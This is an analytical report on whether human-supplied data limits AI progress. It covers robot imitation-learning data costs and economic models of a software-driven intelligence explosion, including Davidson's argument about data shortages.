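*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) examines what makes demonstrations useful, drawing on over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations by doing the tasks with handheld grippers instead of teleoperating a robot. About 90% of the recordings were valid.

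Each policy learned one task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug or putting a computer mouse on its pad. The team varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations used in training, then tested the policies in unfamiliar places or with unfamiliar objects. Testers scored every step of a task, and the team randomly mixed the trials of different policies to limit the testers' bias.

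In the most realistic experiments, each training place had its own object. If $X$ is the number of such settings and $Y$ the shortfall from a perfect score of 1, the results roughly followed a power law:

$$Y=\beta X^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ below zero. For the mouse task, the equation predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 settings. A policy trained on 32 settings scored about 0.93. Together these figures imply that halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many settings.

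Repeating the task in the same settings soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per setting, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 settings. In another test, the team had over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, but scores stopped improving at about 800.

Lin and colleagues then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in eight unfamiliar places. The number of hours is therefore a poor measure of a robot dataset's value, since a hundred operators in one building may add less to it than four people who visit 32 rooms.

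The evidence is limited because each fitted curve has only six points and all four tasks are short. The team thinks a robot that could follow instructions for any new task would need data from thousands of tasks. The policies also relied on earlier data, because they started from DINOv2, an image model pretrained on a large collection of pictures. When the team trained the same image network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

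### The 100,000-year gap

Suppose a company employs 100 operators who each record for 8 hours a day on 250 days a year:

$$100 \times 8 \times 250 = 200{,}000 \text{ hours a year}$$

With teleoperation, they would need 100 robots, and the calculation doesn't include time for repairs or for putting the towels back. If only half the recordings were usable, the company would get 100,000 hours. Even if all of them were usable, it would take two and a half years to match the dataset behind GEN-1 and five years to match DYNA-2's.

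Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. That is plausible, since reading Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 86,000 years. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data, and its makers had collected it in under a year. At that rate, he says, collecting as much data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

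This figure depends partly on collection staying at about a year of data per year, a rate that is easy to change by hiring people. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours. Collecting that much would take 100 operators about 4,400 years, but 44,000 operators could do it in ten.

Goldberg's calculation also treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of movement. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words, which can sum up years of someone's experience, while an hour of folding towels mostly repeats the same movements. That suggests robots might need more hours of data than language models. But a robot doesn't have to learn French or chemistry from its own movements, and it can start from a model that already recognises towels. People also learn from far less than 100,000 years of experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for around 117,000 hours, or about 13 years, although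 people learn with a sense of touch that most robot data lacks. The 100,000-year figure is a fair comparison of two stocks of data, but it is of little use for predicting how long robots will take to learn.

Goldberg counts only video that comes with robot motor commands. By that standard, the teleoperated part of GR00T 2's data amounts to 2.7 years, and the gap is still more than 37,000-fold. If an hour of human video were worth as much as an hour of robot data, DYNA-2's million hours would reduce the gap to less than 900-fold.

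The supply of human video can also grow much faster. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that about 4,000 people send the company Micro1 over 160,000 hours of household video a month, or 1.9 million hours a year. The company's vice president for robotics data thinks robots probably need billions of hours, though his company sells this data. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a clothing factory in China where workers earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera while they sew. The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, which is only about 17 hours each. If 440,000 people wore cameras through a year of their usual full-time work, they would record Goldberg's 877 million hours.

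Preparing the footage costs more than filming it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed expert's estimate of about 100 yuan an hour for filming and 500 to 700 for preparation. At those rates, a million hours would cost around 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. That is between 2% and 3% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, so a large developer could afford it. However, the founder of another data company told Yang that only about half of the footage contractors submit is usable.

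Each substitute for teleoperation has different limits:

| Source of data | Human work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator for every hour | Time of people and robots |
| Handheld grippers | A person for every hour | People's time |
| First-person video | A person for every hour, often during ordinary work | People's time, and missing information about touch |
| Simulation | Building scenes and checking results | Accuracy of the physics |
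| Generated video | Making the recordings the generator learned from | Accuracy of the generated movement |
| Robots' own trials | Occasional help and supervision | Robots' time |

### What human video adds

Generalist gives the following success rates on real robots. GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
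| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns give the better evidence that human recordings help, because they compare GEN-0 with and without pretraining. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and learned from its own attempts, so more data doesn't fully explain its lead. Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

The company had earlier fitted a scaling law to GEN-0:

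$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $D$ is the number of recordings used in pretraining, $L$ is the error in predicting the next action after further training on a task, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16 groups of tasks, but Lin and colleagues found that this kind of error often doesn't correlate with how well a robot performs. Generalist's blind trials on real robots are more convincing. When each model received 5.6 hours of task-specific data, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often. The highest success rates still required both the full pretraining set and over 550 hours of task-specific data.

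Dyna Robotics also claims a scaling law. Across 15 benchmark tasks, its policies did better the more human video they had learned from, and the success rate on high-precision manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%. Both companies sell robot models and chose their own tests, so these results need independent confirmation.

Nvidia tested human video more directly, on 72 tasks. Using all of the video instead of none raised GR00T 2's success rate on a real robot from 50% to 70%, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. 易 describes the same figures as progress through the tasks, which is a weaker result than completing them. On either reading, GR00T 2 was still well short of 100% with hundreds of thousands of hours of video.

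A few minutes of data from the right robot can then have a large effect. On 50 tasks the robot had not practised, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) points out that Nvidia chose these tasks from those where the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The 95% therefore doesn't apply to arbitrary new tasks. An engineer at Generalist told The Robot Report that about 50 recordings, four minutes in total, were enough to teach a robot to use a tape dispenser up to ten times in a row.

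The most valuable additional human data may therefore be a short demonstration on the actual robot, although it works so well only because the model has been pretrained. This also seems true of older models. EgoScale, an Nvidia project that used 20,854 hours of human video, also needed matched demonstrations by people and robots and further robot training, according to EconoTimes. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets developers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application.

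A robot can sometimes perform a task that nobody has demonstrated on that robot. GR00T 2 learned four laboratory procedures from video taken by cameras on a person's head and wrists, and then had some success at all four with robotic hands. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts with an industrial robot 80% of the time, although nobody had recorded that robot folding anything. Experienced operators did about as well when they first tried the task on it. π0.7 had already learned folding from other robots, so it was applying an existing skill to a new robot.

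Video is weakest where the task depends on touch, because hand tracking shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. GR00T 2 doesn't process direct touch data, and Infobae reports that it sometimes misses subtle errors such as a half-turned screw. A humanoid robot that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time.

Language models can replace some demonstrations of long tasks. Nvidia combined GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that divided the work into steps and checked progress. Together they assembled a toy plane, tractor and car from scattered parts in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. The reasoning model's planning ability came from text that people had already supplied. The extra reasoning also slows the robot, which waited over seven seconds on average between decisions in a rubbish-sorting test.

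### Simulation and generated video

A simulator can record the exact position of every joint, run faster than real time and restart after each failure. According to Goldberg, simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because small errors in friction or surface shape change what happens when a gripper closes. An error of less than a millimetre can cause a robot to drop a glass, so policies that work in simulation often fail on physical objects.

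Developers therefore tend to use simulation alongside real recordings. NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data. People still have to build the simulated scenes, and developers need real robots for the final tests.

A video model can instead generate footage of a robot doing a task. The footage contains no commands, so another model has to infer them from the robot's movements. Nvidia's DreamGen adds these inferred commands before a policy learns from the video, according to AI Engineer. The commands can be wrong even if the video looks realistic, and if the video model gets contact or friction slightly wrong, it will pass the mistake on to the policy.

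As with synthetic text, much of the content of generated video comes from earlier human recordings. VentureBeat reports that DreamDojo, a model that predicts how a scene will change as a robot acts, was trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. Generating another thousand hours takes only computing time, but a model trained without footage of a certain material tearing has little basis for showing how it tears.

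### Robots that practise

Robots can also learn from their own attempts, through the same kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for language models, and can come to outperform the people who taught them. Generalist's GEN-1, which learned partly from experience, folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 seconds for earlier models. Generalist says it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of an earlier model to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. Its general-purpose model, π0.7, later matched the specialists, so other robots may be able to benefit from what a few have practised.

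Unlike Go programs, robots have to practise in real time. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds would need 11 years of nonstop work to make as many attempts as the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in 40 days. With 100 robots, it would take about 40 days. For short tasks, a large fleet can therefore make up for slow practice, if something unfolds the boxes and checks the results. But if a task takes an hour, 100 robots get only 2,400 attempts a day.

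People can help robots by giving verbal instructions instead of operating the controls. A robot running π0.7 failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. Developers can train a model on these sessions so that the robot later does the task unaided. Coaching still takes a person's time, but it doesn't require skill at operating the robot.

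Robots already in commercial use can collect training data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That is about as much as the 100 imaginary operators would record in a year. People step in when a machine drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. But the task and surroundings hardly change, so the data covers much less than a general-purpose robot would need.

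A robot also has to be useful before anyone will give it a job. Goldberg proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of where an arm can move, until robots are reliable enough to work and collect data. They could then move on to similar tasks, as Ambi's robots did when they went from sorting packages to stacking them. This reduces the need for demonstrations, but robots still need time in the physical world to learn each new skill.

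## What do growth models predict if human data stops growing?

Several economists and AI researchers have modelled what would happen to AI progress if AI systems took over AI research. They mostly ask whether this could lead to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates rapidly without matching growth in hardware. Hardly any of these models treat human data as a separate input, but with extra assumptions we can work out what they imply if human data stops growing.

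### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with a toy model. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. Later doublings take more papers because the easiest ideas have gone, and the outcome depends on how many more:

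| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months taken by each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the second case, the times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than eight months, so progress in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months. Real progress would reach physical limits first.

The returns to research effort, $r$, measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, $r$ is $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or 0.63. If it takes only 1.5 times as much, $r$ is 1.71. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1, slows when it is below 1, and continues at a constant rate when it equals 1.

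Chan and colleagues describe the same process with an equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the research effort. $\lambda$ is how much adding researchers helps, given that they may duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, effort grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The growth rate rises only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

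*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated $r$ by comparing past growth in software efficiency with the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates for three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

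Averaging the three areas gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, residual connections came to language models from work on computer vision, which isn't included in a count of language papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. If compute is given two thirds of the weight, as they suggest, $r$ is about 0.96. This measure leaves out research outside the company, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

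They also consider what happens if automated researchers multiply but the compute for experiments stays fixed. Under one standard assumption about how researchers and compute combine, this cuts every estimate of $r$ by two thirds, which puts them all below 1. The case for acceleration is therefore uncertain even if data is not a constraint.

### Subtracting the growth in human data

These estimates attribute all of the measured improvement in software to research. Chan and colleagues leave limits on data out of their equation for simplicity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts data as part of software and assumes software progress has only two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. If some of the past improvement came from people supplying more or better data, and that supply stops growing, research alone will achieve less than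 these estimates suggest.

Suppose cumulative research doubled over some period while software efficiency doubled 1.2 times, and growth in human data produced a fifth of that improvement. Research then accounts for only 0.96 doublings. More generally, if a fraction $s$ of measured software progress came from growth in human data, the corrected value is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=(1-s)\,r$$

It falls below 1 when $s$ exceeds $1-1/r$, which is about 17% when $r$ is 1.2 and 47% when $r$ is 1.9. This correction is a simple illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies.

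The fraction $s$ includes only improvements that needed additional human work, such as new expert solutions or recordings of skills that earlier data didn't cover. Gains from curation, such as a better filter for old web pages, count as research instead, and automated researchers could continue that work after people stopped writing. Most of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found from better text would therefore count as research.

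Growth in the amount of pretraining text mostly doesn't belong in $s$ either, because the language model studies behind these estimates already count it as compute. Chan and colleagues also point out that most estimates of $r$ leave out post-training, where developers use most of the human work they pay for. So $s$ could be small in the published estimates even if current models depend heavily on paid human work. Including post-training would probably raise the estimates of both $r$ and $s$.

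Human data can matter a lot even if $r$ stays above 1. With the average values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and an $s$ of 20%, the corrected $r$ is 1.11. If we make the correction by raising $\beta$, the first doubling takes 5.6 months instead of 4.5, and each later doubling takes 91% as long as the one before instead of 76%. Progress would then take more than four and a half years, rather than a year and a half, to become ten times faster than at the start. By then software would have to be about 19 million times better, compared with less than 400 times in the original calculation, so physical limits might well end the acceleration first.

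Conversely, progress can start very fast even if $r$ is below 1. In Forethought's example, $r$ is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If a shortage of human data pushed $r$ down to 0.7, AI progress could still be very fast for a while before slowing.

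A similar correction applies to compute. Chan and colleagues explain that past estimates may credit research with gains that were possible only because compute was growing, such as those from architectures that help mainly in large training runs. Anyone who assumes that both compute and human data stop growing should therefore make both corrections, without subtracting the same gain twice.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets a central estimate much closer to the threshold. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks (efficiency). Each has its own returns to research, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both exceed 1 in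 49% of his simulations, which he warns is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The model has no input for training data, so it doesn't predict the effects of a shortage. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate web text as an easy gain that researchers have already used up, which treats curation as research with diminishing returns. But his estimate of 1.07 may leave little room for error. If growth in human data explained only about 7% of efficiency progress, the corrected value would fall below 1.

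He measures efficiency mainly by how far the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond has fallen for openly released models. Some of that fall may come from distillation, and therefore from the human work behind larger models, but nobody has measured how much.

### A model with several loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a graph, with arrows from each input to what it helps produce. Better algorithms and more training compute raise AI capabilities, while capable AI systems and human researchers discover better algorithms. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%.

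With $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ for the pace at which it improves and $C$ for capabilities, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term describes how existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The second describes the main loop, in which better algorithms raise capabilities and higher capabilities speed up the discovery of algorithms. The elasticities along a loop multiply, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

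In a larger version of the model, data is another input to capabilities. The condition looks the same, but a shortage of data can weaken the effect of algorithms on capabilities. Suppose the first term is 0.4, $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ is 1.5 and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 0.5. The sum is $0.4 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 1.15$, and progress accelerates. If a data shortage halves the effect of better algorithms, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ falls to 0.25, the sum drops to 0.775, and progress fades.

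In a further version, data is no longer fixed. More capable AI raises economic output or a company's revenue, which pays for more data, which raises capabilities again. Cunningham and colleagues assume here that data accumulates in proportion to output. Spending on human data has risen with developers' budgets, but the work still takes experts just as long, and beyond some point more money would mainly raise wages. Cunningham and colleagues have no estimate of how strongly data affects capabilities, and they list developers' spending on data among the figures they would like companies to publish.

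To test the acceleration condition against current evidence, they rearrange it into three factors:

$$\text{return to research}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The return to research plays the same role as $r$. They set it to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, as the *Rosetta Stone* study does. The index's relationship to training compute suggests that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ of 6.5.

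The remaining factor, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much each extra point increases research effort. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15% per point. At that level, doubling the efficiency of algorithms also doubles the research effort that goes into improving them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of roughly 9% for each of the 16 points. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

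Their 9% average is probably too high, because it relies on staff judging their own productivity and researchers' work is only one input to research. But the recent gain may be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be at least 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. Using his figure and leaving the others unchanged roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough. But if growth in human data supplied more than about a sixth of that progress, the corrected threshold would rise to around 9%. So Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself depends on the growth rate they chose.

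Data may also affect the 4.5 points per doubling. That figure comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and the larger training runs usually used more text too. If extra compute or better algorithms gave only 3 points per doubling when the text stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 15% to 23%.

### A fixed stock of data

The elasticities in these calculations describe small changes. An intelligence explosion would involve very large ones, and a shortage that hardly matters at first can become severe. A simple formula shows how. Let $A$ be the quality of algorithms and $D$ the amount of human data, and suppose that

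$$\text{output}=\frac{1}{0.5/A+0.5/D}$$

Neither input is useful without the other. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar formula for two necessary algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. With $D$ fixed at 1, output is 1 when $A$ is 1, 1.82 when $A$ is 10, and 1.98 when $A$ is 100. Output never exceeds 2, however good the algorithms get. Over the same values of $A$, the elasticity of output with respect to algorithms falls from 0.5 to 0.09 to 0.01, so the effect shown by the arrow in the graph nearly disappears.

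The ceiling of 2 depends on how well algorithms can replace data. Economists often write such formulas as

$$\text{output}=\left(0.5A^{\rho}+0.5D^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where a negative $\rho$ means that neither input can fully replace the other. The example uses a $\rho$ of −1. With a $\rho$ of −0.2, the ceiling rises to 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gets a similar result for research labour and compute, where a $\rho$ of −0.2 implies that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A fixed input can therefore stop progress almost immediately or only after an enormous improvement, depending on a number that nobody has measured for human data.

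The formula also assumes that better algorithms don't help a model learn more from each example. If they do, the amount of effective data grows even though people supply nothing new. Suppose better algorithms multiply the usefulness of data by $A^{\gamma}$:

$$\text{output}=\frac{1}{0.5/A+0.5/(A^{\gamma}D)}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0, we have the original example. With $\gamma$ at 1, algorithms that are ten times better also make the data ten times as useful, and the ceiling disappears. It also disappears for any value in between, but output grows more slowly:

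| Quality of algorithms | No effect on data ($\gamma=0$) | Partial effect ($\gamma=0.5$) | Full effect ($\gamma=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 18 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 61 | 1,000 |

Removing the ceiling isn't enough for progress to accelerate. If research effort grows in proportion to output, in the long run it grows in proportion to $A^{\gamma}$, and acceleration requires $\gamma r$ to be above 1. This means $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.83 if $r$ is 1.2, or 0.53 if $r$ is 1.9. In the middle column of the table, progress would therefore continue without limit but slow down, even at the higher estimate of $r$. As in Tadepalli's model, the slower of two kinds of improvement determines the long-run result.

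### Do better algorithms save data?

There is some evidence that better algorithms reduce the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues briefly cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for the claim that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which would mean that data is unlikely to become a bottleneck. When Ho and colleagues compared a 2012 network with GPT-3, they attributed nearly 90% of the algorithmic gain to "data efficiency".

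This is weak evidence, however, because the study couldn't separate the effect of better learning methods from that of better text. If people had to write some of the better text, the result could even be a sign of dependence on them.

Experiments that keep the data fixed are more convincing. Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain is the clearest case in language modelling, but it took far more compute, and an intelligence explosion driven only by software would have no new chips to supply it. More efficient software would get more out of the existing chips, but some of that gain would go toward making up for scarce data.

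Forethought also reports that the playing experience programs needed to reach a given score in Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months. Epoch AI's earlier central estimate of $r$ for this kind of data efficiency was 1.6, so additional research seems to have been quite productive at reducing the data needed. But developers can generate as much playing experience as they want, and these programs didn't have to learn from a limited set of human examples.

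On balance, the evidence is against a fixed ceiling for language models, at least in the near term, and favours a value of $\gamma$ above 0. It doesn't show that $\gamma$ is as high as 0.53, let alone 0.83. Most of the experiments are small, and a single improvement in data efficiency doesn't show that more will follow.

Ho and Whitfill want experiments to measure how much of software progress comes from data. They say that if most of that progress came from better data, they might consider an intelligence explosion less likely. This reasoning is sound when people have to supply the data, but much weaker when the gains come from filtering.

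Filtering could still produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They think filtering pretraining text would probably produce a one-time gain, after which progress would slow to the pace of whatever automated researchers couldn't improve as easily.

The value of $\gamma$ may also differ between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI research needs from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI agents can test a change to a training program without asking a person, so human data may hardly limit them there. If research ability followed the last column of the table and robots' skill at handling objects followed the first, algorithms 100 times better would raise research ability 100-fold but not quite double the robots' skill. AI research could then accelerate by itself, because the loop runs only through the narrow capabilities.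 Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might still improve the broader capabilities, for example if automated researchers discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples.

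## Could automated researchers make the data that people now supply?

Better algorithms might make up for missing data, but nobody has measured how well, so it is unclear how far a fixed stock of human data would hold back automated research. In September 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought instead looked for the most convincing ways a data shortage could stop a software-driven intelligence explosion. He concluded that shortages would slow one but not stop it from accelerating. He thinks automated researchers could make much of the data that people now supply, and then invent learning methods that need far less of it.

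### Three phases

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three phases, each with its own data problem:

| Phase | What happens | Data problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Training runs keep growing until AI matches human researchers | Few records of how good researchers work |
| Software-driven explosion | AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside data centres | Human data falls behind what the systems need |
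| Wider deployment | AI learns thousands of other jobs | Few records of how people do those jobs |

He puts the start of the explosion at roughly the point where a company's AI systems alone could make progress as fast as its human researchers alone. Using both might then be like having ten times the research labour. If labour accounts for half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast ($\sqrt{10}$).

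Davidson is less confident about how soon AI will reach that point. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning on one task continues to teach a model little about others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. People might therefore have to supply a lot more data before automated researchers can make it instead.

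He doesn't expect the amount of data to matter during the explosion itself. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which by definition doesn't require more data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Compute also stays roughly fixed in this scenario, which leaves little room to train on much more text.

This is a good argument about the quantity of data, but it doesn't address quality. Davidson accepts that much of the past gain in software efficiency may have come from better data, which is also a main theme of Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. For that trend to continue, data has to keep improving even if the amount doesn't grow.

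### Data better than people can make

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled student's solution is below the ceiling, and a recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment is close to it. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, which brings data closer to the ceiling. Filtering data mostly removes material far below the ceiling.

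To go above the ceiling, AI systems would have to make better examples than any they had seen. A model could work on a problem for much longer than usual, and developers could then train the next model to produce the improved answer directly. AlphaGo Zero did something similar when it learned from the moves its own search had found. AI systems could also set problems that nobody can yet solve but whose answers are easy to check, as human experts already do.

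Davidson thinks these methods will work but be harder than copying experts. Long thinking also uses compute that other research needs. He therefore expects a one-time slowdown in progress when AI passes the ceiling. The slowdown may be small, because data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and software progress in those fields plausibly hasn't slowed.

Davidson also describes a model with the opposite result, in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, but no harder after that. Past trends would then already reflect the growing difficulty, so progress above the ceiling would accelerate more than those trends suggest. He thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because making good data from scratch is quite different from extracting it from people.

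### Techniques that nobody has written about

The other delay comes from how models learn about AI research. A current model understands the Transformer because it has read millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and programs that explain or use it, not just the original paper. If automated researchers invent a replacement, no such literature will exist for it. The systems could then match human researchers on old techniques but do worse than them on new ones.

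Adding the AI-written paper to the next model's training data wouldn't be enough, because current models learn poorly from a few documents. Automated researchers would have to write a large and varied collection of examples that show the technique in use. Davidson calls this extra work the "paradigm tax". Developers could avoid promising techniques that take too much work to teach, but that would slow progress too.

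In his summary, Davidson assumes that every new technique brings the same cost. In his detailed argument, the cost disappears once researchers find methods that let models learn from little data. Progress could accelerate in either case, but the second requires finding those methods during the explosion.

### Does every step slow down equally?

Davidson illustrates his main claim with an example in which, without a data problem, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a data problem makes both steps 50% longer, they take 6 and 1.5 months, so progress still accelerates.

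The claim holds as long as the data problem multiplies every step by the same number. It can fail if later steps suffer more. Suppose four steps would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months without a data problem:

| Effect of the data problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
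| Multiplier starts at 1.5 and grows by half each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Multiplier starts at 1.5 and triples each step | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 97.5 |
| Steps 3 and 4 take three times as long | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

If each step would otherwise take a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and the multiplier grows by a factor $g$ per step, progress accelerates only if

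$$qg<1$$

In the table, $q$ is 0.5, so the multiplier has to double at each step to cancel the acceleration. The average estimates from past AI research imply a $q$ of about 0.76 for each doubling of software efficiency, in which case the multiplier would have to grow by only about a third per doubling. In the last row, a large one-time delay makes the third step longer than the second, and then progress speeds up again.

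The multiplier could grow for two reasons. The first new technique may resemble things people have written about, but the fifth might build on four others that only AI systems have used. Checking may also get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists a loop that keeps running without losing efficiency as one of the assumptions behind recursive self-improvement. Davidson's argument allows the loop to lose efficiency, as long as the loss doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next.

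A reader of Davidson's article suggested that acceleration might not even start until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because researchers have to keep updating their taste as the field changes. Taste learned from old human data would soon be out of date.

The multiplier could also shrink. Davidson expects that AI will eventually master new techniques much faster than people do, because thousands of copies could practise them at once and share what they learned. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. But he is only judging how large the delays would be, and his argument gives no way to calculate whether data problems would slow later steps more than earlier ones.

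### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research group GovAI, thinks the delays would be much longer. He told Transformer that AI research involves many skills people learn from experience, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads.

Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He suspects that collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that working out how to learn from this kind of data would take still longer. Such problems could add several years.

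Chipmaking is a poor test of Davidson's argument, because a software-driven explosion uses existing chips. Reed's point applies better to managing research, but AI companies can watch their own researchers do that every day. Their systems can also try changes to AI software and measure the results, as Chan and colleagues point out.

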